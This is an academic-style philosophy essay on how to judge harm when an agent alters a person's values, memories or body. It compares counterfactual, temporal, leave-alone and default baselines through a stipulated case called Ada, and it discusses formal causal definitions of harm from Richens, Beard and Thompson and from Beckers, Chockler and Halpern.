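# Harm baselines when an agent can alter values, memories or bodies

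## What does it mean to say that someone was harmed?

John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to do as they like so long as they do not harm others, and courts in private law often award damages to compensate for harm. Many philosophers start from the idea that to harm someone is somehow to affect her well-being for the worse, where well-being means how good a life is for the person who lives it. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think that this idea is already an adequate analysis. Others ask what her well-being must be worse than for the effect to count as harm.

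According to comparative accounts, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than in some contrast case, which Immerman calls a baseline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. These accounts can cover acts as well as events that involve no act, such as a falling branch injuring someone. They also tie harm to a particular person, so a devastating point in a debate can help the candidate who makes it and harm her opponent.

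In everyday cases, it is easy to compare how someone's life is going with how it would have gone otherwise. A man who breaks his leg would be better off with the leg whole, and he would say so both before and after the accident. The comparison is harder after an alteration, which is a change that an agent makes to a person's values, memories or body. The person may then judge her life by different values or forget what she used to have, and she may be content. Whether the alteration harmed her depends on choices that don't arise with the broken leg, such as whether to judge her life by her old values or her new ones.

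### Harm, wrong, and harm in one respect

A harm makes someone's life go worse, while a wrong breaches a duty that one person owes another. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

People are often harmed without being wronged. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, borrows Ben Bradley's example of a boulder that falls on someone and harms him just as it would have if a person had pushed it. Someone who uses justified force against an attacker also harms the attacker. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives the example of a billionaire who mislays a thousand dollars and so suffers a small harm. If a thief had taken the money, the billionaire would have suffered the same harm but would also have been wronged.

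Some legal writers define harm so that it includes wrongdoing. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that, in the sense that concerns the law, A harms B only if A's act is faulty, has no excuse or justification, violates a right of B's, and adversely affects B's self-interest. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, drops the requirements of fault and violated rights because they settle a substantive dispute by definition. Under those requirements, strict liability, which makes people pay damages for injuries they caused without fault, would not count as liability for harm. Perry seems right about this, since whether B was left worse off does not seem to depend on A's fault, even though A's blame or liability may.

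A person can also be wronged without being harmed, though such cases are less familiar. A stranger might let himself into an empty house, sleep on the sofa and leave everything as he found it. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, but the stranger had no right to be there. Philosophers call this harmless wronging, and they disagree about how serious a problem it is for theories that base wrongs on people's interests. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* defends such theories by arguing that these cases threaten them only if we also make a significant assumption about how interests and wrongs are related.

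Alterations make it hard to keep harm separate from wrongdoing. Changing someone's values behind her back strikes most people as wrong, and Bradley suspects that people are more likely to call an act harmful when they think it wrong. He also proposes that ethics should give up the concept of harm. Johansson and Risberg reply that his suspicion, if correct, helps anyone who wants a theory of harm, because it gives a reason to discount some of the intuitions that conflict with the theory. Either way, an agent may have wronged someone by altering her without consent, but that leaves open whether her life went worse.

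A second distinction is between harm in one respect, which philosophers usually call *pro tanto* harm, and harm overall. Invasive surgery that saves a patient's life harms her in one respect, because cutting her open is bad for her, but benefits her overall. On Hanna's basic version of the distinction, an event harms someone in one respect if it is bad for her in itself, brings about something bad for her, or prevents something good for her. It harms her overall if these losses together outweigh the matching gains: any good in the event itself, any good it brings about, and any bad it prevents.

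Harm in one respect still matters when someone benefits overall. The invasiveness of the surgery is a reason to develop a gentler treatment that works as well, and if one already exists, the invasiveness can make it wrong to operate. Likewise, an alteration can take something valuable from someone and still benefit her overall. The conflicting verdicts on Ada below are both about overall harm.

### Three theories of well-being

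Adding up gains and losses requires a view of what counts as a gain. The standard starting point is a classification of these views that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it. The objections below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she liked. She could have the experience of writing a great novel, for example, without writing anything. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If he is right, something besides experience matters to how well a life goes.

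Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. They explain what is wrong with the machine, because the would-be novelist wants to write a novel and does not write one there. But desires can be easy to create. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for more of it every morning, with a free and endless supply. If satisfied desires add up, each dose improves the addict's life. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls gave a hard case for the second proposal, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be best for her. Others find this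 incredible, and it is not clear what argument could persuade either side.

According to objective list theories, some things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right, not merely because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Critics call such lists elitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them.

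### What a comparative judgement of harm needs

To judge harm comparatively, we score a person's actual life and her life in the baseline, then subtract one score from the other. If the baseline life scores higher, the event harmed her overall, and the difference is the size of the harm. The subtraction makes sense only if three conditions hold.

One question is which baseline to use. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, discusses someone who lives happily in one country but would have been even happier in another, and never finds out. Living in the first country harms him compared with living in the second. Northcott accepts this and concludes that harm is always relative to a contrast, so a single event can harm a person relative to one alternative but not another. Johansson and Risberg resist this conclusion. They point out that whether a man counts as tall depends on who he is compared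 with, but a mosquito bite still counts as harmful in a conversation about deaths. The example shows that small harms do not disappear next to large ones, but it does not show which alternative the bitten person's life should be compared with, and anyone making a comparison has to pick one. The most popular choice is what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual comparative account). Another is how the person fared before.

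The comparison also needs a standard of evaluation, a set of values by which to score the two lives. The philosopher Matthew Hanser poses a puzzle that Northcott uses to show this. Suppose a rich person and a poor person suffer equal declines, and the poor person's decline pushes her below an important threshold. The poor person seems to suffer the greater harm, so Hanser suspects that the size of the decline cannot be all that matters. Northcott answers that the puzzle uses two different measures. The two people may have lost the same amount of money, but then the poor person lost more well-being, and we have to specify from the start which we are measuring. A theory of harm will not usually supply the measure. Rabenberg follows Bradley in asking that such a theory presuppose no particular account of well-being, so the standard has to come from elsewhere.

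Finally, both lives being compared must belong to the same person. In a case from Gardner (2014), Barbara selects for poor health in her child, Billy, whose life is nonetheless worth living. Had she not done so, Billy would never have existed, so he has no other life to compare with this one. Gardner reasons that nothing about his life is worse for him than not existing, so the usual comparison implies that Barbara did not harm him, although what she did still looks objectionable. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining what went wrong in such cases the non-identity problem.

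### How alterations disturb the comparison

Changing a person's values changes the standard for judging whether she was harmed. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* explains how by dividing a person's interests into two groups. Welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, are the means to almost any goal, and people have some of them whether or not they want them. Ulterior interests are stakes in longer-range projects, such as writing a book or raising a family. A person has a stake in these projects because she wants them, so if her wants change, these interests change too. An agent who makes a novelist indifferent to novels has therefore removed the interest that would have made the unwritten book count as a loss.

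Feinberg argues that corrupting someone's character can harm him only if he already had an interest in being good. This rule uses the person's values before the corruption as the baseline. If we used only his values afterwards, a corrupted person who was content with his character would not count as harmed.

Seana Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm and takes a harm to be a condition severely at odds with the person's will. Rabenberg's example of a genius suggests that harm doesn't depend only on a person's present will. A brain injury leaves the genius with average intelligence and average volitions, so nothing in her new condition conflicts with what she now wills. Rabenberg judges that the injury still harmed her, and not just because it damaged her brain. This is an intuition about a case, but many people will share it. On Feinberg's view, the injury could also be a harm if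 she had made a project of her intellect beforehand.

How much altering a person changes the standard for judging harm to them depends on the theory of well-being. Under a desire theory, new desires directly change how good each outcome is for the person. Under hedonism, an alteration matters through what the person comes to enjoy. Under a strict objective list theory, the standard stays the same.

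Altering someone's memory can damage the evidence of a harm without changing the values by which she would judge it. Suppose an agent erases a woman's memory of a close friend, leaves everything else about her alone, and the friend moves away. Asked whether anything is missing from her life, she honestly answers no, but her answer is worthless as evidence because she no longer has the information to make the comparison. She may care about friendship as much as ever, and might well judge that she had lost something if someone showed her the old letters. Larger erasures can also raise a question of identity. Psychological continuity over time is made up of overlapping links, including memories, intentions, beliefs and character, and an agent who cuts enough of them puts in doubt whether the lives before and after belong to the same person.

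Changes to the body mostly begin by altering a person's circumstances, such as what she can do, how much pain she is in and how others treat her. Hanser's example is the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, whose legs are shattered in an accident and who then receives bionic legs that let him run faster and jump higher than before. Northcott says that the accident harms him if we assess his well-being straight afterwards, and benefits him if we count the time after the operation. These two assessments differ only in the period they consider, and the same values could be used for both. But a new body can also gradually change a person's values. If the man comes to care more about speed, he will rate his new legs more highly than he would have before, and we again have to ask which values to judge by.

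### Ada's case

One invented case will help compare the answers that follow. Ada loves music and her family. An agent alters her so that she abandons both and is content to catalogue stamps. She resembles Rawls's mathematician, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, except that someone else gave Ada her desire.

Ada's original values are what she cared about before the alteration, and her altered values are what she cares about after it. We can use each set to score both the life she would have had without the alteration and the life she has now.

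| | By her original values | By her altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered life, with music and family | 70 | 30 |
| Altered life, with stamps | 20 | 90 |

Just before the alteration, Ada's life scored 60 by her original values, so it would have become somewhat better by those values if the agent had left her alone.

These scores are stipulated, not based on any theory of well-being or on data from real people. They are also assumed to lie on one scale, so that a point in the left-hand column is worth as much as a point in the right-hand one. That is a large assumption, because Ada before the alteration and Ada after it disagree about nearly everything the scores are meant to measure.

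The alteration severely harms Ada by her original values, leaving her 50 points worse off than she would have been without it, but greatly benefits her by her altered values, leaving her 60 points better off. Both verdicts use the same baseline and rest on the assumption that the woman with the stamps is Ada. They would conflict even without a common scale, because her original values rank the unaltered life higher and her altered values rank it lower. The common scale is needed only for claims about size, such as the claim that the benefit in the right-hand column exceeds the harm in the left-hand one.

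## What should an altered person's life be compared with?

Ada's life with the stamps scores 20 by her original values. Whether the alteration harmed her, and how badly, depends on the baseline we compare that score with. We can see how much the baseline matters by changing only it and still scoring every life by her original values.

### Four baselines

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the baseline is the life Ada would have had without the alteration. Philosophers usually explain this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. In Hanna's version, an event harms someone overall exactly when she fares better in the closest possible world without the event than she does as a result of it. The closest world is the one most similar to ours in other respects. For Ada, that world contains her unaltered life, which scores 70, so the alteration left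 her 50 points worse off.

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, credits the account with being simple and explaining why death can harm people. Someone who dies tomorrow loses the good years she would otherwise have had. He also clarifies how to apply the account to acts nobody has performed yet. To judge whether escaping from a labour camp would benefit you, we should compare escaping with staying in the camp, not with your actual life outside one. So an agent that is still considering an alteration should imagine carrying it out, and then ask what would have happened in that situation if it had held back.

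The temporal account uses a simpler baseline, the person's well-being before the alteration. Ada's life scored 60 just before the alteration, so she lost 40 points. Few philosophers defend this account, because it seems to give absurd results. Suppose a doctor gives a terminally ill patient a drug that slows her decline but cannot stop it. She is worse off after the drug than before, yet the doctor surely did not harm her. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, replies that this objection conflates two questions, whether the patient is in a harmed state and whether the doctor harmed her. The patient is in a harmed state because her health is failing, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed her. Unruh offers the temporal account only to answer the first question.

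A second objection concerns a patient who is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that delays her recovery. She is no worse off than she was just before the drug. Unruh replies that she is still worse off than she was before she fell ill, and that the doctor has made this harm last longer. The reply seems right about the patient, but it moves the baseline back to before her illness and leaves open how far back to look in other cases. If Ada's life scored 80 in her twenties and had fallen to 60 by the time the agent arrived, her loss could be 40, measured from the agent's arrival, or 60, measured from her twenties.

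Unruh accepts one counterexample to the temporal account. Someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, so on that account she suffers no harm, however bad the pain. Unruh therefore adds a non-comparative condition. On this hybrid account, a person suffers harm if and only if her life is going badly in itself or she has less well-being than she had before. The second condition covers a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points, and who is still doing well but has less well-being than before. It also covers Ada, whose well-being fell from 60 to 20.

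Unruh's hybrid account concerns harm in one respect. Unruh rejects adding the two kinds of harm into an overall total because they are measured against different baselines. For the loss of well-being, Unruh suggests multiplying its size by how long it lasts, so a drop from 100 to 50 for ten years is a loss of 500. If Ada's scores are levels that hold from year to year, thirty years with the stamps is a loss of 1,200. Unruh calls this formula overly simple, but it reflects the fact that a permanent loss is worse than a brief one.

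Zhou, in *What it means to suffer harm*, defends the temporal account of suffering harm while calling it the most unpopular one. That still leaves the question of who or what did the harming, which causal accounts try to answer. As Johansson and Risberg define them, an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. There are at least three ways to understand "bad state":

- a state that is bad in itself;
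- a state in which she is worse off than before;
- a state without which she would have been better off.

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, argues for the second, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. The agent caused Ada's fall from 60 to 20, so on this view the agent harmed her. Zhou does not commit to a theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgements about what causes what. But the view requires that causation be more than counterfactual dependence, as the next case shows.

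A default baseline is an alternative that we specify in advance and use regardless of what would have happened. The most natural default for an alteration is leaving the person alone. If the agent had left Ada alone, her life would have scored 70, so she lost 50 points. The counterfactual account gives the same answer here, and the two accounts will agree as long as the agent would otherwise have left her alone.

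### When the agent's next choice was worse

Suppose instead that if the agent had not made Ada a contented cataloguer of stamps, it would have altered her more drastically, into a life that scores 5 by her original values. Her actual life is the same in both cases, but the baselines now give different answers about whether she lost anything.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Actual score | Result for Ada |
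|---|---|---|---|
| What would have happened otherwise | 5 | 20 | gains 15 |
| How she fared before | 60 | 20 | loses 40 |
| Leaving her alone | 70 | 20 | loses 50 |

Philosophers call it preemption when a harmful act forestalls another cause that would have done as much harm or more. In Alastair Norcross's standard example, a man named Knight, furious at a philosopher named Phil, chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Phil is better off choked than dismembered, so the counterfactual account implies that the choking benefited him, which almost nobody believes.

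Discussing this case, Bradley points out that on the counterfactual account, someone can turn his painful acts into benefits just by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise have done something much worse. This matters for an agent that can alter people in many ways, because it will usually have other options, and the one it would have chosen next sets the baseline. If that option would leave Ada at 19, the alteration benefits her by 1 point. If it would leave her at 0, the same alteration benefits her by 20. The agent can therefore increase the benefit it is credited with by adopting a worse second choice, without doing anything more for Ada.

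The problem also affects which alteration such an agent should choose. Carlson shows this with a game of darts in which you can aim at either of two boards. Hitting the first wins you $1,000, but hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200. Hitting the second wins $100, and missing it wins nothing. Suppose that if you hit the first board, your dart would otherwise have landed in the ring, and if you hit the second, it would otherwise have missed. The counterfactual account then implies that winning $1,000 would harm you and winning $100 would benefit you, even though you have no reason to go for the $100.

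Ada's case can have the same structure. One alteration would leave her at 40, and the agent would otherwise have chosen a milder one that left her at 45. Another would leave her at 20, and the agent would otherwise have chosen the drastic alteration, which would leave her at 5. On the counterfactual account, the first harms her by 5 and the second benefits her by 15. An agent that measured harm this way and tried to avoid it would leave Ada at 20 when it could have left her at 40.

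Carlson considers the view that an act harms Ada if the agent could have done something else that would have left her better off. This gives the right answer in the darts case and makes the second choice irrelevant. However, it also counts every act as harmful unless it is the best one for her, so an agent that could have given Ada a life scored 95 would harm her by giving her one scored 94. It also doesn't help with events that nobody chooses, such as a machine tossing one of two coins. With the first coin you win $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and with the second you lose $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If each coin would otherwise have landed the other way up, the counterfactual account makes winning $1,000 a harm and losing $1,000 a benefit.

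### Replies to the preemption problem

Hanna thinks the counterfactual account can handle most preemption cases without revision. In one case, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harms him in one respect, because it is painful and kills him, but it does not harm him overall, because he was about to die anyway. Hanna also suggests treating the two threats as a group. Batman would have lived if neither had occurred, so together they deprive him of his future. By the same reasoning, the alteration and the agent's backup plan together leave Ada 50 points worse off, though the alteration alone leaves her no worse off than she would otherwise have been.

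This works less well when one person controls both threats. Hanna concedes that it is highly counterintuitive to call Knight's choking of Phil a benefit if Knight would freely have done something worse, so he revises the account for free acts. He compares a free act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, where the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight's intention was to hurt Phil. Without it, he would probably have left Phil in peace, so the choking harmed Phil. Hanna does not apply the revision to someone who has lost control of himself. If Knight could only stop himself from dismembering Phil by choking him, Hanna accepts that the choking was a benefit. An agent that could not have left Ada alone would have the same defence.

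Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a counterexample to the revision. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, and Phil would have been even worse off. Hanna's revised account then implies that the choking does no harm. It could likewise imply that an agent did not harm Ada by altering her to make her easier to manage, if kinder intentions would have led the agent to do something even worse to her. This seems a serious weakness, because misguided attempts to improve people are a large part of the worry about alterations.

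Others think the baseline depends on the conversational context. Norcross proposes that an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been under the alternative that the context makes salient. Talking about Knight's temper might bring the dismemberment to mind, while talking about Phil's injuries might bring to mind a peaceful afternoon. Norcross accepts that harm, understood this way, has no fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and concludes that many facts about which acts harm people are secure. In Ada's case, appealing to context does little to settle the dispute, because the agent and Ada's family will find different alternatives salient, and we would need a reason to side with one of them.

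Immerman's own solution is the leave-alone default, on which an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done nothing to her. Phil would have been better off if Knight had done nothing, so the choking harmed him. The account also avoids the opposite mistake of counting a helpful act as harmful. If you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, you might otherwise have taken her out for a meal that she would have enjoyed even more. In that case, the counterfactual account implies that your kind words harmed her, while the leave-alone default implies that they helped, because she is better off than if you had done nothing.

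The leave-alone default has trouble when an agent does several things at once. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) imagine Alexander kicking Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the song harmed him, although it only gave him pleasure. In a second case, the kick is softer and the song is nicer, so the victim is better off than if she had been left in peace. The account then implies that the kick did not harm her.

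The second case matters more for alterations. Suppose an agent cures Ada's arthritis, which makes her life 15 points better, and at the same time changes her character in a way that makes it 10 points worse. She is 5 points better off than if the agent had left her alone, so neither act counts as a harm. An agent could use one large favour to keep many small, damaging alterations from counting as harms. The counterfactual account avoids this problem because it compares her life with one in which she is cured but her character is unchanged.

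Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs. One is to judge only the agent's total effect on the person. This gives believable results but leaves open the original question of whether a particular act harmed her. Another is to compare a world where the agent does only the act in question with one where it does nothing. This fails when two acts work together. For example, two chemicals might cause enormous pleasure in combination but enormous pain if given singly. Someone who injects both at once harms nobody, but under this repair each injection would count as a harm.

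The leave-alone account also has trouble when someone else poses the threat. In an earlier case of Johansson and Risberg's, Knight has an equally violent brother, who would have choked Phil if Knight had ignored Phil. The account then implies that Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg now admit that this result is not obviously unacceptable, because the danger from the brother was already under way. But if a second agent were ready to alter Ada into the life scored 5, she would also score 5 if the first agent left her alone, and the first agent's alteration would again seem to benefit her by 15 points. The account avoids this result only when the worse plans are the agent's own. The temporal and historical causal accounts do better here, because nobody's plans can change the fact that she used to be at 60.

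### Failing to make someone better off

In a different case, the agent never alters Ada's values. It plans to give her a piano and lessons with a great teacher, which would raise the value of her life from 70 to 90, but then changes its mind. The counterfactual account implies that this change of mind harms her by 20 points, which is an instance of the omission problem. In Bradley's standard version, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but decides to keep them. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them.

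Hanna replies that the account does not make every missed chance a harm. It applies to events, and it is doubtful that things that never happen are events. Even when there is an event, such as a decision not to give Robin the Batmobile, the closest world without it may be one where the idea never came up, and Robin would have been no better off there. But Batman had already decided to give Robin the golf clubs, so Hanna accepts that keeping them harmed Robin. Hanna argues that if the Joker had talked Batman out of the gift, the Joker would have harmed Robin, and Batman's own change of mind deprived Robin of the same thing. Readers who find this too strong can set a minimum size for harms, although that won't help when the lost benefit is very large.

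Justin Klocksiem focuses instead on how firm the intention was. If selfishness made Batman waver, he might not have handed over the clubs even without this particular change of mind, so in the closest world Robin may still get nothing. Hanna agrees about such cases but points out that a firm intention can collapse for other reasons, such as a stranger mocking the gift. The verdict on Ada's piano, and so the size of her loss, would then depend on how steady the agent's generosity was, which is odd.

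The other two baselines avoid the problem. Ada's life has gone from 60 to 70, so she has lost nothing by the temporal account, and she is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Unruh thinks this is the right answer and supports it by observing that people who lose well-being generally have a claim to compensation, while people who merely miss out on a benefit do not. Unruh holds that Bob suffers no harm if Ann stops him from buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket. Ann's interference may still be wrong, because she actively prevented a benefit.

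Unruh's answer becomes harder to accept when the benefit is a person's own development. Suppose an agent freezes Ada's musical ability, so that her well-being stays at 60 instead of rising to 70. She is no worse off than before, so on the temporal account she is not harmed. The same is true of a child whose mental growth an agent stops at age five, provided that she stays as happy as she was. Unruh discusses a related case in which someone drinks a potion that will make her more athletic, then a second potion that cancels the first. Unruh says that whether the second potion harms her depends on whether a potential for future excellence already adds to her well-being. A temporal theorist could say the same about the child, but would then have to count the child's prospects as part of her current well-being, which reintroduces claims about what would have happened.

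### What if there is no fact about how life would have gone?

The score of 70 for Ada's unaltered life is stipulated. In a real case, somebody would have to establish how her life would have gone, and there may be no fact to establish. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that counterfactual accounts get most standard cases of harm wrong for this reason. In most of them, he argues, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. He thinks this is a stronger objection than those based on special cases, which have limited force. He also applies it to accounts that consider the absence of a state the event caused, rather than the absence of the event itself.

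*Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet 2022) describes one way such gaps could arise. On the standard view, "if I had let go of this ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the nearest worlds where I let go. But if physics is chancy, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply, there is a tiny chance that the ball would hang in the air. A world where it does breaks no laws and matches ours up to the moment of release, so it is among the nearest worlds, and the sentence is therefore not true.

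The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose someone dies at twenty. In three of the nearest worlds where she lives on, the rest of her life adds 2, 4 or 6 to its value. In a fourth, a freak event damages the pain centre of her brain, and the rest of her life subtracts 10. Her death has no determinate value for her, and its possible values range from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. A few of the nearest possible versions of Ada's unaltered life surely contain disasters like this. If so, it isn't strictly true that Ada would have been better off without the alteration.

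A defender can accept some indeterminacy. Pitcovski and Peet do so in the case of Ruth, who dies just before a coin toss that would have sent her either to buried treasure or to kidnappers. It seems reasonable that nothing settles whether her death was good or bad for her. If Ada's altered life scores 20 and her unaltered life would have scored somewhere between 60 and 80, the alteration harmed her by between 40 and 60 points, and every value in that range is a harm. The freak worlds are a problem because they widen the range to include benefits.

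A defender can exclude them by changing the theory of counterfactuals. She might insist that exactly one world is closest, as a brute fact, require only that Ada be better off in most of the nearest worlds, or count worlds with freakish events as more distant. Pitcovski and Peet object that each of these changes fails when the actual world is itself freakish. They imagine a person whose life is heading for a total of −100. A process begins that would raise it to 150, but an event stops the process. By an extraordinary fluke that could not have happened without the event, her life gains 300 and ends at 200. The event has benefited her by 50, since she would otherwise have had 150. If the event had not occurred, she would have had 150, and in the worlds nearest to that one where it does occur, the fluke is missing and she ends at −100. So the event's absence would have benefited her by 250,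 five times as much as the event did, even though she is better off with the event.

It is not clear how much this should worry a defender. Pitcovski and Peet deny that the problem is confined to strange marginal cases, and they lean towards rejecting the counterfactual account. But they also think that no rival on offer can explain the harm of death, so rejecting the account would leave that harm unexplained. And the problem as they state it is hardly specific to harm. We do say that the ball would have fallen, and whatever justifies that claim presumably also justifies saying that Ada would have kept her music. This reply is weaker against Wingårdh, who holds that the relevant claims about what would have happened are not true in most ordinary cases of harm. Someone who agrees with him may want a baseline that does not depend on such claims. Ada's score of 60 before the alteration is one,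 since it is a matter of record, but the leave-alone default is not, because its score of 70 is also a claim about what would have happened.

### Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition

Two groups of computer scientists have expressed these ideas mathematically, partly so that automated systems can take harm into account. Both use structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes and, where needed, from background factors outside the model. To work out what would have happened under a different action, we replace the equation for the action and recalculate every variable that depends on it.

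Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account but compare what happened with a chosen default action. Call the action taken *a*, the context *x*, the observed outcome *y* and the default action *ā*. The model gives the probability of each outcome *y\** that the default would have produced, in light of what actually happened. For each of these outcomes we take the person's utility under the default, subtract her actual utility, and replace any negative result with zero. The harm is the average of these shortfalls, weighted by probability:

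h = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The benefit is the same sum with the subtraction reversed. To estimate an action's harm beforehand, we also average over its possible outcomes.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The two treatments have the same survival rate, but half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the second treatment has an expected harm of 0.1 and the first has none.

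Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage in expected utility over the default. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second), so maximizing expected utility gives no reason to prefer either. They therefore subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the utility. With λ at 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. A larger λ makes the decision-maker less willing to risk harm for benefit.

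Suppose the default is to leave Ada alone, which would have given her an 80% chance of a life scored 85 and a 20% chance of an illness that left her at 10. Her unaltered life still scores 70 on average. The alteration leaves her 65 points worse off in the first case and 10 points better off in the second, so the expected harm is 80% of 65, or 52, and the expected benefit is 20% of 10, or 2. The net loss is 50, as before, but the definition also counts the 20% chance that the alteration spared her something worse.

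Averaging also gives a defender of counterfactual harm a response to indeterminacy. A freak world with a probability of one in a trillion makes almost no difference to the average, whereas on the standard view of counterfactuals it can stop a claim from being true. But averaging yields only an expected amount of harm and doesn't determine whether this particular person was worse off. Pitcovski and Peet argue that the related idea that counterfactuals can be true to a degree brings back a version of their puzzle about flukes.

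Someone still has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for a drug, and the standard clinical policy for medical negligence. If we chose the agent's drastic second plan as the default for Ada, the harm would be zero and the benefit would be 15. If an institution altered everybody in this way and we took its usual practice as the default, no alteration that followed the practice could count as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern raise this objection with a medical example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did not harm the patient.

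### Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of utility, between 0 and 1, that represents how well the person could expect to fare. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one.

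Much depends on what "caused" means. On a simple view, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition from Halpern, which lets us hold some other facts fixed as they actually were when we ask what the alternative act would have led to. In the case of Batman's heart attack, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

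Ada's case works in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, her actual life scores 0.20, her life after the drastic alteration would have scored 0.05, and her unaltered life would have scored 0.70. With the default set at 0.70, her actual life falls below it, so the first condition holds. If we hold fixed that the drastic alteration did not happen and remove the actual alteration, Ada keeps her music and her family and scores 0.70, so the second condition holds too. The actual alteration therefore harmed her, whatever the agent had planned to do next.

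Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that the person would not have fared even worse if the agent had taken the alternative with nothing else held fixed. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob believes that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car did strictly harm him.

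The same thing happens with Ada. In a model where the agent can only carry out the actual alteration or fall back on the drastic one, the actual alteration is a harm but not a strict harm. If we add the option of dropping both plans, the actual alteration is a strict harm as well. Much of the argument about preemption then becomes about which options the agent really had, which seems to be the right question.

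The default utility also covers omissions. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so not receiving them leaves him at the default and does him no harm. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set at the start of every season, the default would plausibly include the clubs. Likewise, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength because people who disagree about harm often disagree about what the default should be. The flexibility can also be a danger for Ada, because altering her would no longer count as harming her if alterations became so common that people expected a life scored 0.20 and the default followed their expectations.

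Both definitions also require a utility function, and each model contains only one for the person affected. Richens and colleagues use it to represent the user's preferences. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility function but allow others, such as a parent's when judging whether refusing a child ice cream harms her. Neither definition covers cases in which the utility function itself changes, so somebody has to decide beforehand which of Ada's two sets of values to use.

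The results above all use her original values. By her altered values, her life with the stamps scores 90 and her unaltered life scores 30. If leaving her alone is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula then gives no harm and a benefit of 60. If leaving her alone is the only alternative in the model, Beckers and colleagues' second condition fails at any default utility, because that alternative scores lower than the alteration.

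## Whose values should score the outcome?

The alteration harmed Ada according to one of her two sets of values but not the other. Changing the baseline would not help us choose between them, so we will keep it fixed at her unaltered life and vary only the standard of evaluation.

| Standard of evaluation | Unaltered life | Altered life | Result for Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original values | 70 | 20 | loses 50 |
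| Her altered values | 30 | 90 | gains 60 |
| The values she holds in each life | 70 | 90 | gains 20 |

Another possible standard is the values Ada would have held if nobody had interfered. If she would have kept loving music and her family, these are the same as her original values and she loses 50. If she would have changed anyway, the result could be different.

### Original values

The main advantage of scoring the outcome by Ada's original values is that the agent can't tamper with them. However much it makes her love stamps, her life with the stamps still scores 20 by those values. They were also the only values she had when the agent acted.

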